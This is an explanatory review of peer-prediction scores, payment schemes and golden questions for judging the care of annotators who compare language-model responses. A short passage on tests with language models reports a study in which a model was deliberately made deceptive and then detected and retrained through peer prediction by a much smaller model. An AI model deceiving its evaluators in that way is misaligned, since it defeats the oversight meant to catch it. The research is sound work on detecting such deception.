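No published study appears to have used f-variety on comparisons of language model responses, though researchers have continued to ask people to predict others' answers. *Eliciting Thinking Hierarchy without a Prior* (2021) asked between 28 and 298 people per questionnaire to answer questions, including problems from the board game Go, and to write down what they thought others would answer. But the Go problems have correct solutions, and participants named likely answers instead of estimating percentages. If 28 people answered by tossing coins, their f-variety would average 0.13 even with only three prediction levels.

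*TASTE* (2026), which introduces a dataset of designers' judgements of AI-generated graphics, tests for guessing without asking for predictions. Five raters judged several designs for each prompt. The researchers compared the ratings with those expected from five people answering at random, using three measures:

- how similarly each pair of raters ranked the designs;
- how large the majority was when one design was compared with another;
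- how often the majority's preferences formed a cycle, with design A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

The size of the majority is easy to misread on its own. Five raters choosing at random produce majorities of three, four or five, which average 69%. If three raters ranked the designs in one order and two in exactly the reverse order, every majority would be 60%, so they would look less decisive than random raters. But they would never produce a cycle, while random raters sometimes would. Together, the measures can therefore distinguish opposed tastes from guesses even with five raters, because each rater has judged several designs. If each rater had compared only one pair, a three-to-two split would look the same in both cases.

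## Mutual information between annotators' answers

If two annotators judge many of the same comparisons, a developer can look for informative answers without asking anyone to predict anything. Suppose Ann and Bob both see the same 100 pairs of wedding toasts and pick the better toast in each. Knowing Ann's choice makes it easier to guess Bob's if both judge carefully and their tastes are related, but not if Ann tosses a coin.

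Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced this idea, called peer prediction, in 2005. Their method required knowing in advance how people's answers were related (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025, *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*). The Bayesian truth serum avoids this by asking people to predict others' answers. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013, *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*) instead gave people several similar tasks. Their method handled only two options and assumed that any two people's answers were positively related.

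*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) removed both restrictions with a method called correlated agreement. It identifies which pairs of answers occur together more often on the same task than on different tasks, and gives credit for those pairs. If Ann likes formal toasts and Bob likes informal ones, the method gives them credit for disagreeing.

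### Two requirements for a score

Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, showed that these methods can all be understood as measuring the mutual information between two people's answers. They allow any measure of it that meets two main requirements:

- Distorting her answers, for example by replacing some with guesses, never raises an annotator's score. (Information theorists call this the data processing inequality.)
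- Independent answers score zero.

Together these requirements mean that a score is never negative on average. Ann could always replace her answers with coin tosses, which would score zero, and under the first requirement this can't be an improvement.

Plain agreement fails both requirements. If Bob marks most responses "safe", Ann may agree with him more often by marking everything "safe" than by reading the responses.

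Standard mutual information, measured in bits, meets both requirements. Adding guessers to a group could raise the mutual information between choices and predictions, but Ann can't raise her score here by guessing, because guessing distorts her answers without changing Bob's.

### Determinant mutual information

Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, proposed a measure that is easier to estimate from a few tasks. Suppose Ann and Bob judge carefully and have similar tastes, so that their choices have these probabilities:

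| | Bob chooses A | Bob chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Ann chooses A | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Ann chooses B | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The determinant of a two-by-two table is the product of the cells on one diagonal minus the product of the cells on the other. Here it is 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.15. Determinant mutual information is the absolute value of the determinant. It is 0 when the choices are independent, because the two products are then equal. Its maximum with two options is 0.25.

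If Ann guesses half the time, half of her answers follow the table and the other half spread evenly over the four cells. The large cells fall to 0.325 and the small ones rise to 0.175, which gives a determinant of 0.075. If she always guesses, every cell is 0.25 and the determinant is 0. A random-answer rate of e multiplies the determinant by 1 − e, the same factor by which it reduces a majority's lead in preference data.

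Other distortions work similarly. Suppose Ann reports B in a share u of the cases where she prefers A, and A in a share v of the cases where she prefers B. The determinant is then multiplied by 1 − u − v, which lies between −1 and 1, so its absolute value can't grow. It stays the same only if she reports every answer faithfully or reverses every one. The score therefore can't be used to detect an annotator who has misread the instructions and always marks the worse response, though a few comparisons with an obvious answer would reveal the mistake. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that, without prior knowledge of how answers are related, no method can always score honest answers above reversed ones.

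### How many comparisons the score needs

Annotators often share only a few comparisons, so a score should at least be right on average when calculated from a small, fixed number of them. Mutual information in bits does not meet this requirement. If two coin-tossers share 10 comparisons and the developer applies the usual formula to their counts, the result averages about 0.09 bits, although the true value is zero. That is higher than Ann's true value of 0.07 bits when she guesses half the time. Averaging over thousands of such pairs would not remove the error.

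This is because the probability of any particular set of results on d comparisons is a product of d probabilities from the table. The average of any scoring rule is therefore a polynomial in those probabilities, of degree at most d. Mutual information in bits contains a logarithm, so it can't be written as such a polynomial.

Two comparisons are enough to estimate the determinant, because it multiplies only two probabilities at a time. But if Ann and Bob have opposite tastes, the determinant is −0.15, and Ann could raise it to 0.15 by reversing all her answers. Dasgupta and Ghosh needed only two tasks because they assumed that annotators never have opposite tastes. Kong removes the sign by squaring the determinant, which takes four comparisons. The developer splits the comparisons into two halves, counts the combinations of answers in each half, and multiplies the two determinants.

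With only four comparisons, this score is right on average but too noisy to judge any one annotator. For careful Ann and Bob, it is 0 about 88% of the time, 1 about 10% of the time and −1 about 1% of the time. For two coin-tossers, it is 0 about 94% of the time, and 1 or −1 about 3% of the time each. With 100 shared comparisons, a simple estimate of the determinant is typically off by only about 0.02, so it can distinguish 0.15, 0.075 and 0.

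Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, prove that four comparisons is the minimum. With three or fewer, the only score that meets both requirements is always zero. For two options, the proof is short. The average score must be a polynomial that is zero whenever the determinant is zero, so it must contain the determinant as a factor. It also can't be negative, but the determinant changes sign between similar and opposite tastes, so the factor must appear twice. Each term in the squared determinant is a product of four probabilities, so estimating it takes four comparisons.

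With four or five comparisons and two options, the squared determinant and rescaled versions of it are the only measures that work. With six comparisons, other measures become possible. Aznag and colleagues multiply the squared determinant by 16 so that it runs from 0 to 1, which gives 0.36 when Ann and Bob are both careful and 0.09 if Ann guesses half the time.

Aznag and colleagues also improve the estimate by averaging over all possible ways to split the comparisons. Suppose Ann and Bob both choose A on the first two comparisons and both choose B on the last two. Splitting the four into pairs in order gives a score of 0, because neither pair contains both answers. The other two splits give 1, so the average is 2/3. Aznag and colleagues prove that this averaging produces the unbiased estimate with the lowest variance for a fixed number of comparisons. If the number can vary, a different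 measure needs fewer than three comparisons on average.

Finer answer scales need more tasks. Kong (2026) proves in *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* that if both annotators choose among n options, 2n tasks are necessary and sufficient, so a seven-level preference scale needs at least 14 tasks. If Ann gives one to five stars and Bob gives a thumbs up or down, any score for Ann that meets the requirements and can be estimated without bias from a fixed number of tasks is always zero.

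With three or more options, answers can also be related and still score zero. Suppose Ann and Bob can choose A, B or "no preference", and in 18 typical comparisons their choices are:

| | Bob: A | Bob: B | Bob: no preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Ann: B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Ann: no preference | 2 | 2 | 2 |

When Ann chooses A, Bob is three times as likely to choose A as B. Yet the determinant is 0, because the bottom row is the average of the other two. Kong's proof shows that every measure of this kind fails to detect such relationships. A developer with hundreds of shared comparisons could avoid this problem by using ordinary mutual information, which would have little bias with that much data.

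### Opposite tastes, unrelated tastes and shared cues

The determinant can separate some groups that agreement between people cannot. These invented cases assume that the developer shows the toasts in random order, so that each annotator chooses A half the time:

| Ann and Bob | Matching choices | Determinant mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Judge carefully, with similar tastes | 80% | 0.15 |
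| Judge carefully, with opposite tastes | 20% | 0.15 |
| Judge carefully, with unrelated tastes | 50% | 0 |
| Toss coins | 50% | 0 |
| Always choose the longer toast | 100% | 0.25 |
| Always follow the same vote counter | 100% | 0.25 |

Suppose half the annotators like formal toasts and the other half like informal ones. If the two groups are large, agreement averages 50%, the same as if the annotators tossed coins. But the determinant mutual information is 0.15 for every pair, so we can tell from the score that the annotators are divided and not guessing. We don't need to collect predictions or know who belongs to which group.

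The score fails if annotators' tastes are unrelated. If Ann cares only about jokes, Bob cares only about sincerity, and funny toasts are no more or less sincere than others, their choices are independent and their score is zero. Comparing Ann with more people helps only if some of them care about jokes. If one annotator in ten does, her average determinant mutual information is only 0.015. The developer could instead use Ann's highest score with any one annotator, but if she shared 50 comparisons with each of 100 annotators who answered at random, the highest score would typically be about 0.1 by chance.

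Random order matters because the score depends on variation in the answers. If toast A were always better and everybody chose it, the table would have only one filled cell and a determinant of 0, while F-variety would give the same group its maximum score.

Annotators who base their answers on length or a vote counter score higher than those who judge carefully, because careful people sometimes disagree. The requirements do not prevent this, because these annotators replace their judgement with something they share more closely, which strengthens the relation between their answers instead of weakening it.

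### The cheap-signal objection

Kong's proof that honest answers score best assumes that Ann knows nothing about a pair of toasts except which one she prefers. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) point out that people also notice features such as length, formatting and grammatical errors, usually with much less effort than judging quality takes. Annotators can coordinate on these features even if they have nothing to do with quality.

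Gao and colleagues prove that, without prior knowledge of how honest judgements are related, no peer-prediction method can rule out annotators using an easy signal instead of careful judgement. The method scores only the pattern in people's answers. For any pattern that can earn a high score when it comes from careful judgement, there is some situation in which an easy signal produces the same pattern. Annotators who use that signal then earn the same score with less work.

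Extra knowledge about the strength of a preference also causes problems. Ann's preference may be anything from slight to overwhelming, but she can only report A or B. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) finds that methods that reward honesty when people perceive only two possibilities generally fail when they perceive degrees. If Ann barely prefers A and suspects that most people prefer B, she may earn a higher reward by answering B.

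Experiments on whether people exploit such scores have had mixed results. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a 2014 experiment in which online workers played a simple peer-prediction game and could see what each combination of answers would earn. They were less truthful than people who had no incentive to be honest, because they coordinated on untruthful answers. Gao and colleagues cite three other experiments in which people did report truthfully. Annotators who can't see the payments or talk to each other might find it harder to coordinate deliberately, but they could still all gradually come to favour longer responses.

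One reply is to compare some answers with those of a trusted evaluator. Gao and colleagues show that adding peer prediction to these checks can increase the number needed. Suppose careful judgement takes Ann effort worth 10 cents, and a checked answer earns 50 cents more on average if she judged carefully than if she followed length. If unchecked answers earn a fixed amount, checking 20% of answers is enough to cover her effort (0.2 × 50 = 10). Now suppose unchecked answers earn a peer-prediction score, which pays 10 cents more when everyone follows length than when everyone judges carefully. The developer would have to check a third of the answers for careful judgement to pay everyone as well as following length. Gao and colleagues prove that, under fairly natural conditions, none of the peer-prediction methods they examined would reduce the number of checks needed.

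This argument assumes that each item has a true quality that the trusted evaluator can detect. On matters of taste, the checks have the same weaknesses as any other comparison with an expert.

Another reply is to remove the influence of a superficial signal, such as length, from the score. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang et al., 2025) does this for annotators who copy their answers from a language model. The developer has a language model label the same items, groups the items by the model's label, and scores the relation between annotators' answers within each group. The same method would work for length if the developer grouped pairs by which response is longer. Among pairs in which A is longer, two annotators who follow length always choose A, so their answers don't vary and they score zero. Two careful annotators still score above zero if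 they share preferences about more than length.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested the assumptions behind this on two datasets of subjective labels with five types of language model. When the developer used the same model as the cheats, people's labels remained more closely related to each other than the models' labels were. That is enough to detect annotators who copy or guess on some items and answer honestly on the rest. In simulations with mixed crowds of honest annotators and cheats, the method was more robust than the alternatives they tried. But two sets of labels from language models usually remained somewhat related even within the groups, so the method isn't guaranteed to catch people who combine their own judgement with the model's in cleverer ways.

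The developer also has to know which low-effort cue to remove. If annotators follow a cue that nobody has thought of, they will still score well. Removing a known cue can also penalise sincere annotators. An annotator who really prefers shorter answers would look the same as one who picks them to save time, so both would score zero.

### Do higher scores mean better answers?

Even without low-effort signals, a score that rewards honesty on average may be a poor guide to who gave good answers, because an individual annotator's score also depends on luck. Kong's 2019 paper proves that determinant scores rank annotators correctly on average if each item has a true answer, annotators' errors are independent given that answer, and at least three annotators are informative.

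In *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, Burrell and Schoenebeck (2021) define measurement integrity as a score's ability to reflect the quality of a person's answers. They tested peer-prediction methods for it in simulations of students grading each other's work and on real peer grades. Most of the methods tracked quality poorly compared with simple baselines, and those that tracked it best were also the easiest to game. Adding a statistical model of how graders behave made some methods both better at tracking quality and harder to game.

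A small calculation shows how such a trade-off can arise. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues define a score's sensitivity as how fast its average rises with effort, divided by its standard deviation. When Ann and Bob are careful and share four comparisons, plain agreement has a sensitivity of 1.5, while Kong's determinant score has a sensitivity of about 0.55. Agreement is easier to game but much less noisy. With 100 comparisons, both have a sensitivity of about 7.5, so Kong's score is no longer at a disadvantage in this example. Burrell and Schoenebeck's students had far less data, since a course typically has around 10 assignments and each student grades 3 to 6 submissions for each.

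Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, found that researchers had used at least three metrics to compare peer-prediction methods, sometimes with contradictory results. They show that two of the metrics are equivalent in certain contexts and explain why the third diverges. Their own metric expresses a method's effectiveness as the share of answers that would have to be spot-checked to do equally well. A method equivalent to checking 2% of the answers, for example, may not be worth a developer's trouble if an expert could check 5% cheaply. For subjective questions, though, both measurement integrity and spot-checking need a definition of a good answer that means more than agreeing with someone.

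### Repeated runs of one worker

A peer's answers are a noisy substitute for the task, so two annotators' answers generally share less information with each other than either shares with the task. *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (Robertson, 2026) illustrates this with a task that has two equally likely states. If a worker reports the state correctly 90% of the time, her answer carries 0.53 bits of information about the task. If a second worker is equally reliable and makes independent errors, the two disagree 18% of the time, and their answers share only 0.32 bits. A worker's low score can therefore reflect her peer's errors as well as her own.

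Robertson replaces the peer with repeated runs of the same worker. In the simpler of two versions, the worker answers a task and then answers it again from scratch. If the answers differ, the score is −1. If they match, the worker answers new tasks until one gets the same answer, and the score is the number of new tasks minus 1. With two equally common answers, this takes two new tasks on average, so a match scores 1 on average. The worker who is right 90% of the time matches herself 82% of the time and averages 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64. A worker who tosses a coin matches half the time and averages 0.

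The average equals a form of mutual information between the answers and the task, and a second version of the procedure gives the information in bits. Neither version requires a peer or a correct answer, but nobody knows in advance how many runs either will take. If an answer is rare, producing a match may take hundreds of new tasks.

This solves the problem of unrelated tastes. If Ann always prefers the funnier toast and Bob always prefers the more sincere one, each scores 1. But an annotator who always picks the longer toast also scores 1, since length is a fact about the task. The procedure also requires independent runs. A developer can restart a language model with no memory of its first answer, but a person may remember hers. Ordinary tests of self-consistency have the same weakness.

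*Refinement* proposes entropic refinement, a measure of how finely a rater uses a scale that needs only one set of ratings from one rater. Someone who gives nearly every response a 2 would score low, and someone who spreads ratings over all five levels would score high. In real grant reviews, overall merit scores were more refined than scores on individual criteria. The measure can reveal a rater who barely distinguishes between items, but not one who guesses, because random ratings would also cover the whole scale.

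### Tests on language models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses peer prediction to evaluate and train language models. It scores a model's answer by how much that answer helps a second model, called the expert, predict a third model's answer. Training with these scores restored most of the truthfulness that an 8-billion-parameter model had lost when it was deliberately made deceptive, even though the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters. Models asked to judge answers directly did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than a hundredfold.

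Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, asked a language model whether two responses came from the same source, such as the same document. They estimated mutual information from how often it recognised real pairs and rejected mismatched ones. When they altered the responses to try to fool this method, it still distinguished faithful responses from problematic ones with a score of 0.70 to 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Models that judged quality directly scored 0.54 to 0.67.

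In both cases, honest answers had a common basis outside the models, either a correct answer or a source document. Two models that write about taste may instead share habits from similar training data. Robertson and Koyejo warn that information can stop tracking quality if responses share content that doesn't help the reader. For example, if two models ended every wedding toast with the same stock joke, it would be easier to predict one model's toast from the other's, but the toasts would not be funnier.

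## Paying for comparisons that cannot be checked

A developer who cannot check a comparison can still pay annotators based on how their answers relate to other people's. The simplest scheme pays a bonus whenever two annotators agree, but it rewards people for guessing what the majority will say. Suppose Ann prefers wedding toast B to toast A and knows that 80% of people prefer A. If the others answer honestly, lying raises her chance of earning the bonus from 20% to 80%. Annotators who know nothing about the majority can exploit the scheme too. If they all see the toasts in the same order and always pick the first, they agree every time, while honest annotators would agree on this pair only 68% of the time.

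Dasgupta and Ghosh deal with such coordination by adding a penalty. Ann gains when her answer matches Bob's on the same task and loses when it matches his answer on a different task. If everyone always picks the first toast, the gain and the loss cancel.

The penalty should equal the agreement that chance alone would produce, so the method assumes that every task has the same odds of each answer and that answers to different tasks are independent. Chen, Feng and Yu object that answers to comparisons are related. If people prefer toast A to B and B to C, they will probably also prefer A to C, so Bob's answer about B and C is not a neutral baseline for Ann's answer about A and B.

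This objection matters most when annotators compare many pairs from one set, such as ten drafts of the same toast. If each prompt has only two responses, a comparison of toasts and a comparison of legal answers share no response, so the assumption is more reasonable.

### A payment that uses a third response

Chen, Feng and Yu score comparisons using the relationship between them. They assume strong stochastic transitivity: if most people prefer A to B and most prefer B to C, then the majority preferring A to C is larger than either of those majorities. For example, if 80% prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, more than 80% must prefer A to C. The Bradley-Terry model meets this condition because its score differences add up, and it gives 90% in this example.

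To pay Ann for comparing A with B, the developer finds a third response, C, and two other annotators. Bob compares C with B, and Carol compares C with A. Each answer s is 1 if the annotator prefers the response named first and −1 otherwise. Ann receives the bonus-penalty payment:

s(Ann) × s(Bob) − s(Ann) × s(Carol)

She gains when her answer matches Bob's and loses when it matches Carol's, which gives four possible results:

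| Bob prefers | Carol prefers | What their answers imply | Pay if Ann says A | Pay if Ann says B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C to B | A to C | A beats B | 2 | −2 |
| B to C | C to A | B beats A | −2 | 2 |
| C to B | C to A | C is best | 0 | 0 |
| B to C | A to C | C is worst | 0 | 0 |

Ann earns money when Bob's and Carol's answers together imply the order she gave, and loses money when they imply the opposite. Nobody else has to judge her pair, and each person needs to judge only one pair. The developer can add 2 to every payment so that no annotator owes money.

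Ann earns more by answering honestly because her preference is evidence about the other two comparisons. If she prefers A to B, A is probably a good toast and B a poor one, so C is more likely to beat B than to beat A. Suppose people prefer the best of three toasts to the middle one 70% of the time, the middle one to the worst 70% of the time, and the best to the worst 84% of the time. Ann starts with no idea how the toasts rank. Once she finds that she prefers A to B, there is a 57% chance that Bob will prefer C to B and a 43% chance that Carol will prefer C to A. On average, she earns 0.26 by answering honestly, loses 0.26 by lying and gets 0 by tossing a coin.

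This makes honesty an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing her own behaviour while the others stay honest. If everyone always picks the response named first, the bonus and the penalty are both 1 and each person earns zero. More generally, if Bob's and Carol's answers don't depend on the toasts, both are equally likely to match Ann's, and her average pay is zero whatever she does. Chen, Feng and Yu prove that honesty pays more than any other equilibrium in which everyone follows the same rule, except reversing every answer, which pays the same. They also prove that any payment based on these three answers that always favours honesty must be a rescaled version of this one, plus an amount Ann cannot influence.

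The payment is noisy, so a careful annotator in the example would need about 100 comparisons for her average pay to be twice its typical chance error. Her average pay also falls when other people guess. If everyone guesses on 40% of the labels, it drops from 0.26 to 0.09, because a guess by either Ann or her peers makes their labels unrelated.

The strong form of transitivity also matters. In one of the paper's examples, 90% of people prefer the best item to the middle one and 90% prefer the middle one to the worst, but only 60% prefer the best to the worst. All three majorities fit a single ranking, yet an honest answer would lose 0.21 on average.

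### A test on sushi rankings

To test whether the payment would work with real tastes, Chen, Feng and Yu used an existing dataset in which people had ranked ten kinds of sushi. They selected 249 respondents with similar backgrounds, all women aged 30 to 49 who had spent more than five minutes on the ranking. For each woman, they drew three kinds of sushi and two peers at random 100 times, calculated her payment from the rankings each time, and averaged the results.

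With the real rankings, 76% of the women had positive average pay. When the researchers replaced everyone's answers with coin tosses, about half did. Replacing only one woman's answers with coin tosses also lowered her pay. The result did not depend on choosing similar people, since 78.5% of all 5,000 respondents in the dataset had positive pay. Among the 249 women, only 69% of the possible sets of three sushi satisfied strong transitivity, so the payment apparently can still work with some violations.

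Average pay was only 0.14 on a scale from −2 to 2. Even if every woman's true average had been 0.14, luck in the draws would have put roughly one in six below zero, so many of the women with negative pay may not have had unusual tastes. The test shows that the respondents' answers would have earned more than guesses, but they ranked the sushi without expecting any such payment, so it doesn't show that the payment would make people more honest.

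### Opposed tastes and shared cues

People with unusual tastes can lose money by being honest. Suppose 70% of annotators like formal toasts and 30% like informal ones, and the two camps rank toasts in opposite orders. With the same probabilities as before within each camp, honest members of the majority would average 0.10 and honest members of the minority −0.10. A member of the minority who knew this could earn 0.10 by reversing her answers. If the camps were equally large, everyone would average zero, as they would if they all answered by tossing coins. Determinant mutual information rewards similar and opposite tastes equally, but it works only if two people judge the same comparisons.

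Chen, Feng and Yu acknowledge this limit. They consider their assumption reasonable for items with a widely accepted ranking, including the quality of language model outputs, but not for polarised matters such as political opinions. Wedding toasts probably fall between the two.

One remedy is to choose peers who resemble Ann. The paper describes a version for social networks that pays people for agreeing with a friend and penalises them for agreeing with someone who is not a friend. Among 1,892 users of the music site Last.fm, 76% would have earned positive pay for reporting truthfully whether they listened to Lady Gaga. A developer could similarly group annotators by their past answers. But friends influence each other's tastes, and this payment would reward them for copying.

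Annotators who ignore quality and always pick the longer toast earn more than careful ones, because lengths always form a consistent ranking. If A is longer than B, Ann picks A. She earns 2 when C's length falls between the two, which happens a third of the time, and 0 otherwise. She averages 0.67, compared with 0.26 for careful judgement.

The theorem does not exclude this because, like Kong's proof for determinant mutual information, it assumes that Ann knows only which toast she prefers. Under that assumption she can report, reverse or ignore her preference, but she cannot base her report on length. The objection by Gao and colleagues about signals that take little effort to observe therefore applies here. Once everyone else follows length, an annotator whose taste is unrelated to length scores zero on average by reporting her own preference, so she has a reason to join them. The developer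 could remove this cue by choosing three responses of equal length.

### Pay tied to monitoring

Companies seem to rely more on checking annotators than on peer-based payments. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* describes the current system as an honour code or "cumbersome expert-based checking", and Liu and colleagues say the industry relies mainly on expert checks. Both papers date from 2025 and have a co-author at Meta, but they mention this only in passing and give no figures. The golden-questions paper also quotes a Reddit user who claimed to have earned almost $2,000 on the annotation platform Outlier and wrote that people who cheated "got kicked off and didn't get paid". If that is typical, annotators who fail a check lose the work instead of receiving a smaller bonus.

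Liu and colleagues analyse how a developer could base an annotator's pay on checks of their labels. She checks n labels, either against an expert's or against the annotator's own repeated answers. Under a threshold contract, she pays a fixed bonus if enough labels pass, while under a linear contract, pay rises steadily with the share that pass. They judge each contract by its shortfall, which is how much worse off the developer is than if she could observe the annotator's care directly.

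As n grows, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) with a threshold and 1/n with linear pay. No contract can improve on the 1/n rate. If these rates held exactly, increasing n from 25 checks to 400 would divide the shortfall by about 5 with a threshold and by 16 with linear pay.

The threshold does worse because annotators adapt to it. More checks make the result more predictable, so an annotator can take less care and still expect to pass. She settles just above the threshold, where bad luck can still cost her the bonus. In the model, annotators dislike risk, so the developer has to pay them extra to accept it. If they cared only about average pay, linear pay would achieve the ideal with any number of checks. According to the golden-questions paper, a threshold has one advantage: it gives the developer clearer control over how much care annotators take.

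The type of check affects how much an annotator's pay depends on luck. Suppose she would need $10 more to work carefully than to guess. Full care might raise her pass rate from 50% to 95% on repeated items, but only from 50% to 60% on comparisons with an expert whose tastes differ from hers. If pay rises linearly with the pass rate, it would have to rise by 22 cents per percentage point with repeats and by $1 with the expert to make up for her effort. With 100 checks, luck would then typically move a careful annotator's pay by about 50 cents with repeats and $5 with the expert. However, an annotator who always picks the longer response would pass every repeat and collect the full amount.

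### What makes a golden question valid

A golden question is a known-answer item that the developer hides among ordinary ones. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* sets two conditions for using them with preference data. The answer must be nearly certain, since otherwise a "wrong" answer could be an honest disagreement. The item must also look like the others, or annotators could spot the golden questions and make an effort only on those.

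The paper uses a reward model to find candidates, selecting the pairs with the most confident preference predictions. In most of the six preference datasets examined, more than 90% of the most confident tenth of predictions matched the existing labels.

The researchers then paid 90 people on the recruitment platform Prolific to judge which of two responses was safer. Each person compared nine pairs, two of which were golden questions, and earned a bonus worth half the base pay for getting both right. For half the participants, the golden questions looked like ordinary items. For the other half, they contained an instruction to select a particular response. The researchers compared accuracy on the remaining seven pairs:

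| Type of golden question | Accuracy of people who passed | Accuracy of people who failed |
|---|---|---|
| Looks like an ordinary item | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Contains an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The ordinary-looking questions separated careful from careless people slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The gap between people who passed and people who failed was 11 points with the ordinary-looking questions and 7 with the other type, and a single answer out of seven is worth 14 points. Everyone could earn the bonus, so the experiment cannot show whether it made people more careful. The seven remaining pairs had fairly clear answers, which scoring required, so the results reveal little about how careful people are on close calls.

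Two golden questions are too few, because a quarter of annotators who answer by coin toss would pass both. The paper recommends between a few tens and a hundred. The pass mark should also allow for sincere disagreement. If a careful annotator gives the expected answer to each question 98% of the time, she has a 67% chance of giving all 20 expected answers on a 20-question test. With a pass mark of 18, she would pass 99% of the time, and someone tossing a coin would almost never pass.

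A golden question on a subjective matter is valid only if nearly every careful person would give the same answer, whatever their taste. Some questions about safety meet this condition, such as when one response explains how to poach an endangered animal and the other refuses, but "Dog or cat?" does not. For wedding toasts, the developer could pair a good toast with one that insults the bride. Choosing the good one shows that an annotator is reading, but she could spot the insult at a glance and still choose at random between two good toasts.

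A reward model's confidence does not guarantee that a question is valid. If earlier annotators favoured long responses, the model may be most confident about pairs in which one response is much longer. Golden questions chosen by confidence would then reward annotators who favour the longer response and penalise a careful annotator who prefers the shorter one. The paper suggests that human experts could filter the model's selections, which would help if the experts did not also favour long responses.

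### Judging users by whether they prefer the stronger model

Developers can also collect comparisons from ordinary users. ChatGPT occasionally shows a user two responses to her question and asks which she prefers. She knows better than any annotator what she wanted, but she has no particular reason to choose carefully. The developer cannot insert golden questions into her conversations or ask her to label the same pair twice.

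Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose generating the two responses with different models, one stronger than the other. Careful users should usually prefer the stronger model's response, while people who click at random will choose it half the time. If h is the share of comparisons a user judges carefully and m is how often careful users prefer the stronger model, then

P(user chooses the stronger model) = ½ + h(m − ½)

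This is the dilution formula for random answers, with h in place of 1 − e. If m is 0.8, the estimated h is 1 for a user who chooses the stronger model 80% of the time and 0.5 for one who chooses it 65% of the time. The full method also estimates how care varies across users, which helps when a user has made few choices. The developer then trains only on the choices of users who seem careful.

Cai and Li tested this on 400 simulated users. A reward model determined the careful choices, and the rest were random. In one setting, 80% of the users were almost always careful and the others rarely were. A language model trained on everyone's choices beat the original model on 63% of test prompts. Training only on the 80% of users estimated to be most careful raised this to 67%. When both responses came from the same model, the filter made no difference, because careful and careless users then chose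 each side equally often.

A reward model also determined which language model won. The experiment therefore shows that the filter can recover a taste that all careful users share, but not how it would treat users whose tastes differ.

The main difficulty with real users is telling a mild preference from careless judging. If someone chooses the stronger model 60% of the time, she may judge every pair carefully and mildly prefer it (h = 1 and m = 0.6). Or she may judge only a fifth of the pairs, prefer it every time she does, and choose at random otherwise (h = 0.2 and m = 1). Cai and Li point out that the choices alone cannot separate these cases, and in most of their analysis they assume that m is known and the same for everyone. Setting m to 0.8 would put the careful user's estimated h at 0.33 instead of 1. They suggest grouping users with similar backgrounds and topics, or using a reward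 model to estimate m for each user. This could correct for differences in what people ask about, but a reward model trained on average preferences would still misjudge someone with unusual ones.

### Sincerity or conformity?

Golden questions and the stronger-model test both reward an answer that the developer expects, so they measure sincerity only where sincere people agree. A user who likes short, plain replies might choose the weaker model's response 70% of the time because the stronger model tends to write long ones. The stronger-model test would give her the lowest possible estimate of care, although her choices are clearly not random. A user who always clicks on the longer response would get the highest. Cai and Li suggest that platforms could award credit points or badges for attentive feedback. Users who discovered how to earn them would have a reason to look for signs of the stronger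 model instead of choosing the response they liked.

Golden questions put less pressure on annotators to conform in matters of taste, because the developer scores only a few clear-cut items and leaves them free to disagree about the rest. But annotators have to know this. Golden questions look like ordinary ones, so someone who doesn't know how the developer chose them may give the answer they think is expected on every question. If the developer explains that only clear-cut items count, annotators can answer close calls honestly without being penalized, but they can also get away with guessing.
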